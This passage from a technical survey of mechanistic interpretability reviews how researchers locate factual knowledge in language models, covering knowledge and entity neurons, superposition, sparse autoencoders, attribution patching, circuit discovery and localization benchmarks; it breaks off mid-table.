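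*Darkness Visible* (2026) makes a stronger objection. It applied Dai and colleagues' attribution method to one layer of 3,072 neurons, using 20 prompts. On average, 7.3 of the top 20 neurons for each prompt came from the same group of 27, compared with 0.18 expected by chance. Eight of these neurons appeared for at least 16 prompts, even though the answers were as different as "Paris" and "Jupiter". Zeroing a prompt's top 20 neurons raised the probability of the right answer by 8 percentage points. The paper concludes that the neurons route information rather than store it. The test is small, and Dai and colleagues found almost no overlap between different relations in BERT, so the result may not apply to every model.

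### The case for neurons

Chen and colleagues still consider neurons the most natural unit of study and the easiest to test, but they think the selection needs improvement. Their revised method selects neurons whose scores are high on average and vary little between wordings. When they used it to erase inconsistent facts from LLaMA3-8B, the score on paraphrases rose from 0.04 to 0.30, while perplexity increased by only 9%.

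Yona, Barzilay and colleagues (2026), in *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico*, make a better case for single neurons, but for entities instead of facts. Their title refers to the "grandmother cell", a hypothetical brain cell that responds to one particular person. For each of 200 well-known people, places and other entities, they wrote prompts about various attributes, such as "The role of Donald Trump", and selected the neuron whose activation at the last token of the name was strongest and steadiest. In Qwen2.5-7B, 99% of these neurons were in the first six of 28 layers.

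Multiplying the activation of the Obama neuron by −3 reduced a normalized score for recall of facts about Obama from 1 to 0.123, while the score for Trump stayed at 0.996. Of the 200 neurons, 131 passed a similar test. The test is more drastic than ordinary ablation because a negative activation makes the neuron add the opposite of its usual vector, so it doesn't show that the model would lose the facts if the neuron were just silent.

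The researchers also tested whether activating one neuron could replace giving the model a name. In questions such as "Who is the spouse of X?", they set the model's state at "X" to an average over many entities, then activated the neuron for one of them. They used 109 questions for which the model ranked the right answer in its top five when given the real name. Activating the right neuron put the answer back in the top five for 63.3% of these questions, compared with 1.8% when they activated another entity's neuron. They chose the intervention strength separately for each entity, which they acknowledge may inflate the result.

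The same neuron usually responded to misspellings of Obama's name, and another responded to "Paris" in several languages. But some entities shared a neuron, such as Madrid and the football club Atlético de Madrid, or Troy and Helen of Troy. The causal evidence was also much weaker in most of the other six models tested.

An entity neuron affects many facts about its entity, so it does not hold a single fact. It seems to help the model identify the subject, which would let later components supply the attributes. This would fit the enrichment step that Geva and colleagues described.

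### Polysemanticity and superposition

Many neurons respond to several unrelated things, which researchers call polysemanticity. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) describes a neuron that responds to two types of animal faces and to car bodies. One explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions by giving them directions that are not perpendicular.

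Suppose a network has two neurons and needs to represent three features: "tower", "athlete" and "drug". It can place their directions 120 degrees apart:

tower = (1, 0), athlete = (−0.5, 0.87), drug = (−0.5, −0.87)

The state is the sum of the directions of all active features. To read a feature, the network takes the dot product of the state with that feature's direction and replaces negative results with zero.

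| Active features | State | Tower reading | Athlete reading | Drug reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tower | (1, 0) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Athlete | (−0.5, 0.87) | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Tower and athlete | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| All three | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When only one feature is active, the network reads it perfectly. When two are active, both readings fall by half, and when all three are active, they cancel out. How much this matters depends on how often the features are active together. If each is independently active on 1% of inputs, only about 1% of the inputs with any active feature have more than one. If each is independently active on half of all inputs, the share is 57%. *From Approximation to Emergence* therefore treats rare features as natural candidates for superposition, while common ones may need directions with less interference.

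This arrangement makes neuron ablations hard to interpret. The first neuron has the value 1 for "tower" and −0.5 for the other two features, so it responds to all three. No neuron corresponds to "athlete" alone. Setting the first neuron to zero removes "tower" completely, but also lowers the reading for "athlete" from 1 to 0.75. A researcher who tested only "tower" might conclude that the neuron represents only that feature.

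*Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) found that small artificial networks form both polysemantic neurons and neurons with a single meaning, as real networks do. The paper notes that neurons in the first MLP layer of language models are often extremely polysemantic, which its model would predict if the features there are very rare. The paper treats it as much less certain that the geometric arrangements in its toy networks, such as triangles, carry over to real ones.

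### Finding features with sparse autoencoders

If features don't line up with neurons, researchers need another way to find their directions. The most common tool is the sparse autoencoder, or SAE, a small network that they train on activations from a language model while leaving the model itself unchanged. It turns each activation vector x into a longer list of numbers a, most of them zero, and then tries to reconstruct x from that list:

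a = σ(W x + b)

x̂ = a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + … + c

Here σ is a function that sets small values to zero, and W, b, c and the vectors dⱼ are what the SAE learns. In the version that Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, describe, training minimizes

‖x − x̂‖² + λ · (number of nonzero entries in a)

The first term penalizes inaccurate reconstruction, and the second penalizes using many directions at once. Each dⱼ is a candidate feature, and aⱼ measures how active it is. Training uses no labels, so researchers interpret a feature afterwards by looking at the texts that activate it.

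An SAE describes a state but not how the model computed it. A transcoder is a similar network trained to predict an MLP layer's output from its input. Each transcoder feature has one direction that detects something in the input and another that it adds to the output, much like a neuron's key and value. Researchers can therefore replace the layer's neurons with transcoder features and follow the computation through them.

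The texts that activate a feature show only what it correlates with. To test what it does, researchers can steer the model by adding a multiple of the feature's direction to the residual stream:

x ← x + αdⱼ

If the interpretation of a feature is right, adding that feature should change the output in the predicted way, and adding a random feature at the same strength should not. Researchers can also suppress a feature, or alter the weights so that no component can write in its direction.

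### Features for known and unknown names

Ferrando and colleagues looked for features that indicate whether a model can recall facts about an entity. They asked Google's Gemma 2 models about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted an entity as known if the model got at least two of its attributes right, and as unknown if it got all of them wrong. They looked for SAE features that were active at the last token of known names but not unknown ones, or the reverse, across all four types of entity. The best "unknown" feature in Gemma 2 2B was active on "Michael Joordan" and the invented Beatles song "Turquoise Submarine".

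The researchers steered the chat version of this model while asking 100 questions about unknown entities. Adding the "unknown" feature made the model refuse to answer almost every time, and removing that feature's direction from the weights greatly reduced refusals. Adding the "known" feature reduced refusals only slightly, but it led the model to invent an answer about a made-up player. These features came from SAEs trained on the base model, so the chat model's refusals probably rely on a distinction that existed before its later training.

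These features also affect recall. The attention heads that bring an entity's attributes to the end of the prompt attend more to known names than to unknown ones. Adding the "unknown" feature reduced this attention even for known names. However, the steering vectors were about twice as long as the residual stream vector, a far larger change than normal, so the features may have different effects in ordinary use.

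*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) reports a related mechanism in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. In conversations with a user, a group of "can't answer" features is active by default. Features for known entities and known answers suppress this group, which lets the model answer. When the researchers activated the "known answer" features for Michael Batkin, a name unfamiliar to the model, it named an apparently random sport.

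This mechanism may explain some false answers. When asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model named a famous one that he did not write. Some of the "known answer" features were weakly active, apparently because the name was familiar even though the model lacked the fact. Suppressing these features strongly enough made the model decline to answer. This explanation is incomplete because activating the "unknown name" features was not enough to make the model decline to answer a question about Michael Jordan. These features help determine whether the model tries to answer, but they do not contain the answer.

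### Two-step recall: Dallas, Texas, Austin

Lindsey and colleagues also gave Claude 3.5 Haiku an unfinished sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas, and the model completed it with "Austin". The model may have worked out that Dallas is in Texas and then recalled the capital of Texas, or it may have learned a direct association between Dallas and Austin.

To find out, the researchers trained a cross-layer transcoder with 30 million features to replace the model's MLP neurons. Each feature can write to its own layer and several later ones. For this prompt, they drew an attribution graph, in which nodes are active features and edges show how strongly one feature influences another. They removed the weaker nodes and edges and manually grouped features with similar meanings. They copied the attention patterns from the original model and did not try to explain them.

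The graph contained a path from "Dallas" features to "Texas" features. The "Texas" features combined with features for saying a capital to activate features for saying "Austin". Another path went from "Dallas" to "Austin" without passing through "Texas".

The researchers then suppressed features in the original model. Suppressing the "Dallas" features weakened the "Texas" features but barely affected the features for saying a capital, and the model named other state capitals. When they suppressed the features for saying a capital, the model gave answers that weren't capitals.

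In the most telling experiment, the researchers ran the same prompt with "Oakland" in place of "Dallas" and identified the features for California. They then returned to the Dallas prompt, suppressed the "Texas" features and activated the "California" ones. The model answered "Sacramento", although the prompt still mentioned Dallas. A direct association between Dallas and Austin could not produce this result. The experiment shows that the two-step path exists and can determine the answer, but it doesn't measure how much that path contributes compared with the direct association when nobody intervenes.

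No single feature in this graph stands for the fact that Dallas is in Texas. The fact corresponds more closely to the connection between two groups of features, and each group can take part in many other facts.

In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) repeated the analysis in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct using ordinary neurons. They found 257 neurons that contributed strongly to the answer and picked out 23 with meaningful descriptions. These fell into six groups similar to those in Claude, such as "Texas" and "say a capital". Steering changed the model's top answer for five of the six groups. Across 50 similar questions, steering a single neuron from the "say a capital" group could change the top answer from the capital to the state in most cases.

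Arora and colleagues argue that earlier comparisons were unfair to neurons. Those studies had often compared SAE features with the coordinates of an MLP layer's output, rather than with the activations of the neurons inside the layer. The layer's nonlinear function acts on each neuron separately, which encourages features to line up with neurons but not with output coordinates. On a test of subject-verb agreement, using neuron activations instead of outputs made the circuits about 100 times smaller. With a better attribution method, about 200 neurons were enough to preserve nearly all of the model's preference for the right verb form, roughly the same as the number of SAE features needed.

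Neurons can therefore be useful for tracing a computation despite superposition, but these results don't show that any neuron holds a single fact. The Dallas example involved hundreds of neurons, and the automatically generated description of one neuron in the "Dallas" group was mainly about Houston.

### What features leave unexplained

An SAE or transcoder never reproduces the model's activations exactly. Lindsey and colleagues add error nodes to their graphs to represent the difference, but nobody can interpret these nodes. If the error contains the information that matters for a fact, the graph will show that something is missing but not what. The researchers estimate that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even the successful graphs captured only a small part of the mechanism.

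The set of features also depends on how researchers train the SAE. In feature splitting, one SAE has a feature for landmarks while a larger one has separate features for towers, bridges and statues. In feature absorption, a general feature fails to activate in some cases where it should because a more specific feature already includes the same information. For example, the landmark feature might not activate on the Space Needle because a Space Needle feature already includes the information that it is a landmark. Someone who relied on the landmark feature would wrongly conclude that the model had not represented the Space Needle as a landmark.

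Barez and colleagues list both problems in their 2026 survey, along with features that never activate, duplicate features, and instability between training runs. Two SAEs trained on the same activations from different random starting points can learn different features. So finding a Space Needle feature in one SAE is weak evidence that the model itself uses that direction as a unit, and not finding one does not show that the model lacks the information.

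Researchers disagree about how useful SAEs are. Arora and colleagues point to studies in which supervised methods, which learn from labelled examples, often did better than SAEs at tasks such as steering. They recommend explaining as much as possible with neurons before turning to learned features, and want new feature methods to be compared with neurons as a baseline. Barez and colleagues distinguish ambitious interpretability, whose goal is a complete account of a model's mechanisms, from pragmatic interpretability, whose goal is to develop interventions for particular safety tasks. An incomplete set of features can be good enough for the pragmatic goal, for example if it lets researchers erase an unwanted concept.

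The missing features and unstable boundaries are a more serious problem for locating facts. For this reason, Lindsey and colleagues treat attribution graphs as a source of hypotheses and give most weight to how interventions change the original model's output. The change from "Austin" to "Sacramento" would be evidence of an intermediate step even if another SAE or transcoder split "Texas" into different features.

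## How are many components tested at once and joined into a circuit?

Activation patching needs a separate run of the model for each component tested. GPT-2 XL has 1,200 attention heads, so patching each of them at each position of a 100-token prompt takes 120,000 runs, and patching each neuron takes about 31 million. Testing the connections between components takes even more runs. Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, count 32,491 connections in GPT-2 small, which has only 144 heads. Researchers therefore often estimate the effects with gradients and use exact patching only for the most promising candidates.

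### Estimating every patch from one gradient

Nanda, in *Attribution Patching*, proposed the estimate that most later methods build on. Let M(a) be the score that researchers measure, such as the logit difference, as a function of one activation a. Patching changes a to a + δ, where δ is the difference between the activation's values in the two runs. The exact effect is M(a + δ) − M(a). If δ is small, a first-order Taylor expansion gives

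M(a + δ) ≈ M(a) + δ · ∇M(a)

so the estimated effect is δ · ∇M(a), the activation difference times the gradient. If a head's output changes by (2, −1) and the gradient is (0.5, 0.2), the estimate is 2 × 0.5 − 1 × 0.2 = 0.8.

Backpropagation, the procedure that computes gradients in training, gives the gradient for every activation in one backward pass. Researchers need one forward pass on each of the two prompts, one backward pass, and then one multiplication per component. A backward pass takes about twice as long as a forward pass, so the whole procedure takes about as long as four forward passes. For the heads of GPT-2 XL, this is about 30,000 times faster than exact patching.

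Nanda found that the estimate is decent for small activations, such as the output of one head, and bad for the residual stream, where a patch changes much more at once. He recommends it for generating hypotheses. Patching the highest-ranked components exactly will expose those whose effects the gradient overestimates, but it will miss those ranked too low, because nobody tests them. In *AtP*, Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) identified two kinds of failure that cause a significant number of these false negatives.

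### When the gradient is zero

Suppose the score depends on an activation x through f(x) = min(x, 1), which rises until x reaches 1 and is flat after that. In the clean run x is 2, and in the corrupted run it is 0. Corrupting x changes the score from 1 to 0, so the true effect is −1. But the gradient at x = 2 is 0, so the estimated effect is (0 − 2) × 0 = 0. If we start from the corrupted run instead, the gradient at x = 0 is 1, so the estimated effect of restoring x is (2 − 0) × 1 = 2, twice the true effect.

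Averaging the gradient along the path between the two values solves the problem. Between 0 and 2, the gradient is 1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second half, so its average is 0.5 and the estimate is (0 − 2) × 0.5 = −1. Dai and colleagues used this technique, called integrated gradients, to score knowledge neurons. Hanna and colleagues applied it to the connections between components, or edges, and named the method edge attribution patching with integrated gradients (EAP-IG). They approximate the average with five points, which in this example are 0.4, 0.8, 1.2, 1.6 and 2. The average gradient at these points is 0.4, so the estimate is −0.8. More points bring the estimate closer to −1.

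In a real network, EAP-IG blends the token embeddings of the two prompts, so all activations change together along the path. This lets researchers score every edge with five backward passes, but the average gradient is not exactly the one needed to calculate the effect of patching a single edge. Hanna and colleagues found that EAP-IG's estimates were not consistently closer to the exact effects than the plain gradient's, but they correlated better with those effects, with correlations above 0.8 on all six tasks tested.

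Zero gradients also prevent the plain method from using one common metric, the KL divergence from the clean output. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023) point out in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* that this divergence is at its minimum on the clean run, so every gradient there is zero. EAP-IG can use the metric because its blended inputs lie away from the minimum.

### Correcting the estimates

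Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, analysed the error by taking the Taylor expansion one term further:

M(a + δ) − M(a) ≈ δ · ∇M(a) + ½ δᵀHδ

H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, which describes how the gradient changes. If M(a) = a² and a patch raises a from 1 to 3, the true effect is 8. The gradient term alone gives 2 × 2 = 4, and the Hessian term adds the missing ½ × 2 × 2² = 4.

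Earlier corrections were based on this curvature in the patched component, for example in a neuron's nonlinear function. Zhang and Wang found that most of the curvature comes from the layers after the component. The curvature of the whole network was 2 to 66 times as large as the local curvature, and the two were almost uncorrelated. Correcting the estimates with local curvature alone produced errors of more than 750%.

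Their own correction uses one more backward pass to compute the product Hδ, which is much cheaper than computing the whole matrix. For large patches, they split δ into several steps and correct each step separately. (The example with min(x, 1) needs this, because the second derivative at x = 2 is also zero.) They measured the average error on the five components with the largest true effects, as a share of the range of true effects:

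| Model and task | Gradient only | One correction | Five steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, indirect objects | 18.1% | 12.0% | 3.0% |
| Pythia-410M, indirect objects | 22.3% | 47.5% | 18.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, indirect objects | 19.8% | 8.4% | 3.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, factual recall | 53.2% | 50.5% | 48.7% |
| Gemma-2-9B, factual recall | 60.8% | 57.0% | 56.9% |

The correction works well for indirect object identification if the steps are small enough, but it barely helps with factual recall. Integrated gradients did about as badly on facts in the smaller models. One possible reason is that Zhang and Wang corrupted each factual prompt by replacing a word with a random token, while they only swapped names in the other task. Gradient-based searches for the components behind a fact are still likely to have large errors.

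The second term can also help identify unreliable first-order estimates. Zhang and Wang divide its size by the size of the first-order estimate and flag components for which the ratio exceeds 0.3. In Pythia-410M, this flagged 89% of the estimates that were off by more than half, but only 36% of the flagged estimates were off by that much. In GPT-2 small, exact patching ranked one head of the indirect-object circuit 7th, while the gradient ranked it 27th. The head's ratio was 1.32, and the correction moved it up to 12th.

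A follow-up, *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (Zhang, Zheng and Wang, 2026), finds that the errors of many components have the same sign on a single prompt. It therefore patches a small representative sample exactly and adds the sample's median error to all the other estimates. It then uses the remaining computing time to patch the components with the largest estimates exactly. In Gemma-2-9B, this reduced the average error by 17–26% compared with using the same computing time only on the largest estimates.

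A head's error also tends to recur from prompt to prompt. The researchers measured each head's error on a few factual prompts and used it to correct the head's average effect on new ones. This reduced the error in the averages by 75–79% in two Qwen models, a more encouraging result for factual recall than that of the second-order correction. But the same procedure raised the error on indirect objects by 52% in one of the models. The researchers add that components with accurate individual scores may not be able to do the task together.

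### Nodes, edges and paths

Researchers represent the model as a graph to describe how its components work together. The nodes are usually the attention heads, the MLP layers, the input and the output. Each component's input is the sum of what earlier components wrote to the residual stream, and an edge from u to v represents u's contribution to that sum. To patch the edge, researchers replace u's contribution in the input of v but leave it unchanged for every other component.

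Each attention head has three inputs. It uses one to compute a query at the position that receives information, another to compute a key at each position it could attend to, and the third to compute the value that it moves. The match between query and key determines how much the head attends to a position. The 32,491 edges of GPT-2 small include separate edges for queries, keys and values.

Ordinary patching of a head measures all the effects of its output, including those that pass through later heads. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) introduced path patching to separate these routes. This method replaces the head's output only along chosen paths, such as the one from that head to the queries of one later head, while the other heads receive their usual input. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues later generalized the method to any number of paths, as *Unboxing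 the Black Box* (2025) notes.

### Faithfulness

A circuit is a small subgraph that is enough to perform a task. To test one, researchers run the model on the clean prompt but give every edge outside the circuit its value from the corrupted run. In their 2025 study of language tasks, Hanna and colleagues compute faithfulness as

F = (m_C − m_0) / (m − m_0)

where m_C is the circuit's score, m is the full model's score and m_0 is the score when everything is corrupted. The formula resembles the recovered share in activation patching, but here the researchers corrupt almost the entire model instead of restoring one component. Suppose the full model has a logit difference of 3 and the fully corrupted model has −1. A circuit that reaches 2.4 has a faithfulness of (2.4 + 1) / (3 + 1) = 0.85.

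If the circuit reached 3.4, F would be 1.1. A value above 1 means the circuit favours the right answer more strongly than the full model does, which suggests it lacks edges that work against that answer. Those edges are part of how the model does the task, so the circuit is incomplete even though it scores higher. Hanna and colleagues therefore choose edges by the absolute size of their effects.

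The faithfulness threshold is 0.85 rather than 1, because reaching 1 requires many edges that each contribute very little. Across five models with 2 to 8 billion parameters, the circuits that met this threshold contained on average 0.71% of all edges for subject-verb agreement and 3.00% for a task about the colours of objects.

### The circuit for indirect object identification

The standard example of a circuit comes from Wang and colleagues, who studied how GPT-2 small completes "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". The model gave the right name a higher logit than the other name 99.3% of the time, and the average difference was 3.56. A model can solve this task by finding the names, discarding the one that occurs twice, and outputting the other. The researchers found 26 heads that together carry out something like this procedure.

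| Heads | Where they act | What they do |
|---|---|---|
| Previous Token | The word after the first "John" | Copy information about "John" to this position |
| Duplicate Token | The second "John" | Attend to the first "John" and signal a repetition |
| Induction | The second "John" | Signal the repetition using the Previous Token heads' output |
| S-Inhibition | The last word | Turn the Name Movers' attention away from "John" |
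| Name Mover | The last word | Attend to "Mary" and copy the name to the output |
| Negative Name Mover | The last word | Lower the logit of the name they attend to |
| Backup Name Mover | The last word | Take over if the Name Movers fail |

The researchers worked backwards from the output. They made a second version of each sentence with three unrelated names, then patched the direct path from each head to the logits. Three heads in the last layers clearly raised the logit difference, and two lowered it. To check that these three heads were copying names, the researchers calculated what each would output if it attended fully to a name. That name was among the top five tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

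They then looked for heads that affect the queries of these Name Movers and found the four S-Inhibition heads. They patched the paths into the values of the S-Inhibition heads to find the Duplicate Token and Induction heads, then went back one more step to find the Previous Token heads. Further experiments showed that the S-Inhibition heads pass on which name occurred twice and where it first occurred, and that the position has the larger effect.

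A circuit adds to a list of important heads by showing how they affect one another. A ranking could place the S-Inhibition heads near the top without showing that they change where the Name Movers attend, or that they depend on heads that act at the second "John" to do so.

To test the whole circuit, Wang and colleagues replaced the output of every head outside it with its average over the sentences that used unrelated names. The logit difference fell by 0.46, leaving 87% of the model's performance. But a simpler circuit without the Negative and Backup Name Movers was about as faithful, so faithfulness alone could not show that these heads were missing.

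The researchers therefore added two criteria, completeness and minimality. A circuit is complete if it still behaves like the full model after the same heads are removed from both. If a model has two parallel routes to the answer and the circuit contains only one, the circuit is faithful but incomplete, because removing that route disables the circuit but not the model. The 26 heads passed this test when the researchers removed random sets or whole classes of heads. But when they searched for the sets that would make the circuit and the model differ most, they found some that produced a gap of as much as 3.09, or 87% of the original logit difference. A circuit is minimal if every head in it matters, at least when certain others are removed. Each head passed, though some changed the logit difference by little more than 1% of its original value.

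The circuit also led to a successful prediction. If the model finds the answer by discarding the repeated name, repeating "Mary" as well should cause more errors. After a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" was added, the model rated the wrong name as more likely 23.4% of the time, up from 0.7%. An extra sentence about John had no such effect.

Wang and colleagues traced only attention heads and left the MLP layers running normally. Disabling any one MLP layer after the first did little harm, but disabling all of them made the model unable to do the task. The circuit they found therefore relies on MLP processing they did not trace.

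### Automating the search

Wang and colleagues found their circuit by hand. In 2023, Conmy and colleagues automated part of this work with ACDC, which patches the graph's edges one at a time and deletes an edge if patching it barely changes the output. Edge attribution patching, or EAP, instead estimates the effect of each patch from gradients. Syed and colleagues score an edge from u to v by multiplying the change in u's output by the gradient with respect to v's input, then keep the edges with the largest absolute scores.

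Syed and colleagues compared the results with circuits that people had found by hand, and EAP beat ACDC on two of three tasks. This is surprising because EAP only approximates the kind of patching that ACDC performs exactly. In a small model that completes Python documentation, EAP's scores agreed poorly with those from exact patching (R² = 0.27) and were typically about twice as large. Syed and colleagues note that the circuits found by people are imperfect, which limits what agreement with them can show.

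Hanna and colleagues measured faithfulness instead, on six tasks in GPT-2 small. For subject-verb agreement, EAP's circuits were completely unfaithful until they had 1,000 edges. Many of the heads EAP chose received no input from the rest of the circuit, and it missed the essential edge from the embeddings to the first MLP layer. On naming the country for prompts such as "Tirana, the capital of", EAP-IG's circuits scored at least 0.2 higher than EAP's at every size. Gradients can miss important edges even in the most closely studied circuit, which identifies indirect objects. On that task, both gradient methods levelled off at about 0.6, while circuits chosen by exact patching quickly passed 0.8.

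All these scores measure one edge at a time, so they can miss components that matter only in combination. Li, Khargonekar and Shen (2026) instead score heads as a set in *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers*. Their prompts contain 50 copies of one symbol and 150 of another, or the reverse, and they measure how much swapping the counts changes Pythia-410M's preference between two answer words. They add one head at a time, choosing the one that most improves a combined score for how well the set removes the effect when ablated and reproduces it when patched.

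Intervening on sets of 1 to 12 heads removed 66–92% of the effect, depending on the order of the symbols. Li and colleagues also chose eight heads using only symbols and yes/no answers, then tested them on ordinary language. Ablating these heads lowered accuracy by 8.2 percentage points on questions about which of two claims had more reports in its favour, compared with 0.8 points for random sets of heads. The rest of the model kept running in these tests, so Li and colleagues do not claim that the heads could do the task alone.

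### Circuits for factual knowledge

Indirect object identification uses names from the prompt, whereas recalling a fact requires information the model learned in training. In *Knowledge Circuits in Pretrained Transformers*, Yao, Zhang and colleagues (2024) applied ACDC to factual recall, mainly in GPT-2 medium. They set one edge at a time to zero and deleted it if the log probability of the right answer fell by less than a threshold.

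Researchers built one circuit for each of 14 relations, including social biases and antonyms of adjectives, mostly from examples that the model answered correctly. They then tested each circuit on other examples of the same relation and counted it as correct if the right answer was among its top ten predictions.

| Relation | Edges | Circuit, original examples | Full model, new examples | Circuit, new examples |
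|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country's capital | 451 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Landmark's country | 278 | 0.60 | 0.16 | 0.36 |
| Country's language | 329 | 1.00 | 0.16 | 0.75 |
| Colour inside a fruit | 433 | 0.20 | 0.93 | 0.13 |
| Average of all 14 | | 0.73 | 0.44 | 0.47 |

Yao and colleagues report that circuits containing less than 10% of the model's graph preserve over 70% of its performance. Random circuits of the same size scored zero. Yao and colleagues suggest that their circuits sometimes outperform the full model because they leave out noise from other components.

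The high top-ten score for languages could come from a circuit that promotes common languages whatever the country is. Such a circuit would often have the right language among its top ten, and random circuits would still fail. To rule this out, researchers would need to change the country and check that the circuit's preference among languages changes with it.

In one example, "The official language of France is", head 7 in layer 14 attends from the last word to the subject, "France", and its output already contains "French". Another head in the same layer attends to the relation and promotes words such as "language". Both heads feed into MLP layer 17, after which "French" is the top prediction. This resembles the enrichment and extraction that Geva and colleagues described, except that the answer's rank improves gradually from the early layers on.

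Yao and colleagues also used circuits to examine errors. When GPT-2 medium completed a sentence about the name of Malaysia's currency, both "Ringgit" and "Malaysian" had built up by the middle layers, but a head in layer 15 moved "Malaysian" to the last position. The model seems to have produced the wrong answer even though the right one was available.

Yao and colleagues studied only facts that the model already knew, so *How Do LLMs Acquire New Knowledge?* (2025) follows knowledge circuits as a model continues training. *Pierce the Mists, Greet the Sky* (2025) uses these circuits to study knowledge overshadowing, in which a model answers falsely because more dominant knowledge masks the knowledge that the question calls for. The attribution graphs of Lindsey and colleagues also trace factual recall, but their nodes are features instead of heads and MLP layers.

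What counts as part of a knowledge circuit depends on how researchers disable the rest of the model. If they replace the values of edges outside the circuit with values from a prompt about another country, those edges still carry the information that the sentence is in English and that the answer should be a language, so the circuit needs to contain only what distinguishes France from the other country. Yao and colleagues set the outside edges to zero, so their circuits must also include whatever handles the grammar and the relation, and the usual doubts about zero ablation apply. Several different circuits can also pass the same test, a problem discussed in a later section.

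A circuit of this kind also doesn't show where the weights store a fact. In the French example, MLP layer 17 is a single node, although it contains 4,096 neurons. The graph shows which heads feed the layer and that "French" ranks highest afterwards, but not which neurons respond to France or what their weights contribute.

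## How can a claim about location be checked?

Nobody knows in advance which components of an ordinary language model hold a fact, so there is no known correct answer against which to check a localization method. *LACUNA* (Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues, 2026) points out that using one method's output to judge another is circular, because it measures only whether the two agree. Some researchers have therefore built models in which they chose where a fact is stored.

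### Planting a sequence and looking for it

In *Do Localization Methods Actually Localize Memorized Data in LLMs?*, Chang, Thomason and Jia (2023) used models trained on text from before 2021 and 156 sentences defining things that became well known that year, such as the Gamma variant of the coronavirus. For each sentence, they picked a random 0.1% or 1% of a model's neurons and trained only the value vectors of those neurons until the model could recite the sentence. They then used five localization methods to identify the most important neurons in each layer, and measured recall, the share of the neurons they had trained that a method identified.

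Two of the methods, Slimming and Hard Concrete, come from work on shrinking networks. Both train a mask over all the neurons at once to switch off as many as possible while the model still recites the sentence. A third, integrated gradients, is the method Dai and colleagues used to find knowledge neurons. One of the other two ranks neurons by the size of their contribution to the layer's output, and the other ranks them by how much removing each one alone harms the recitation. The table gives the recall when 0.1% of neurons held the sentence and each method could select 0.1%.

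| Method | GPT-2 small | GPT-2 XL | Pythia-6.9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard Concrete | 56.4% | 47.5% | 46.4% |
| Slimming | 58.9% | 35.4% | 48.5% |
| Removing one neuron at a time | 54.1% | 14.3% | not run |
| Integrated gradients | 53.5% | 13.8% | 29.3% |
| Size of contribution | 11.1% | 7.5% | 34.0% |
| Random choice | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% |

Every method did far better than chance, but integrated gradients missed about 86% of the planted neurons in GPT-2 XL. When Hard Concrete could select five times as many neurons, its recall rose to 68% in that model and 82% in Pythia-6.9B. Chang and colleagues think the masks do better because they test many neurons together.

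The researchers acknowledge a weakness in the answer key. Storing a sentence may not have required all the neurons that were allowed to change, so a method can lose points for leaving out neurons that do nothing. Ordinary training might also store a sentence somewhere quite different from a random scatter of neurons.

For this reason they ran a second test on passages that the models had memorized on their own, including poems, software licences and postal addresses. They removed the neurons that each method identified and checked whether the model forgot the target passage but remembered the others. In Pythia-6.9B, removing the 0.5% of neurons per layer identified by Hard Concrete cut accuracy by 57.7 percentage points on the target and 14.7 on the other passages. With integrated gradients, the losses were 32.3 and 4.9 points. The methods ranked in much the same order as in the first test.

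In GPT-2 XL, removing the neurons identified for one address also damaged the model's recall of other addresses. Either the method was imprecise or the model uses the same neurons for related passages. This test cannot distinguish between these explanations because there is no known location to compare the result with.

### Transformers with a known circuit

Planted neurons can test a list of components but not a claim about how those components are connected. To test such claims, *InterpBench* (Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2024) provides 86 small transformers that each contain a known circuit. For 85 of them, the researchers started from Tracr, a tool that compiles a short program directly into a transformer's weights. Most weights in a compiled model are zero, unlike those in a trained model, so the researchers trained new models to implement the same circuits.

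During training, they patched matching activations in the compiled model and the new one, and penalized the new model if the two outputs differed. They also patched components outside the intended circuit and penalized any resulting change in the output. The second penalty was necessary because models trained without it solved the task, but components outside the circuit influenced their answers.

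The researchers then ran circuit discovery methods on 16 of the models. They scored each method by its AUROC, the probability that it ranks a random edge in the true circuit above a random edge outside it. A perfect score is 1, and guessing gives 0.5. ACDC, which patches edges one at a time, did best overall, but EAP-IG, a variant of edge attribution patching (EAP), was statistically indistinguishable from it. Plain EAP did poorly, possibly because the training left these models with very small gradients.

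Gupta and colleagues treat the benchmark as a minimum requirement, arguing that a method that fails on such simple models will not succeed on large ones. The small gradients weaken this argument, since a gradient method could fail on these models for a reason that does not apply to ordinary ones. The known circuit also depends on the type of ablation used to test it. With mean ablation, only components inside the circuit affected the output, but with zero ablation, some components outside it did too.

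### A common benchmark

Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, compare methods on ordinary models from GPT-2 small to Llama-3.1 8B. The tasks are indirect object identification, arithmetic, multiple-choice questions about colours, and school science questions from a dataset called ARC. One track scores circuits. To avoid rewarding a lucky choice of circuit size, it measures faithfulness f at many sizes and combines the results in two ways:

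CPR = ∫₀¹ f(k) dk

CMD = ∫₀¹ |1 − f(k)| dk

where k is the share of the model's edges in the circuit. CPR (higher is better) rewards circuits that favour the right answer strongly, even more strongly than the model does. CMD (lower is better) rewards circuits that behave like the model. The benchmark also includes one small model with a known circuit for indirect object identification, built in the InterpBench manner, for which it reports AUROC.

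| Method | Known circuit, AUROC | GPT-2 small, names, CMD | Qwen-2.5, names, CMD | Llama-3.1, harder science questions, CMD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
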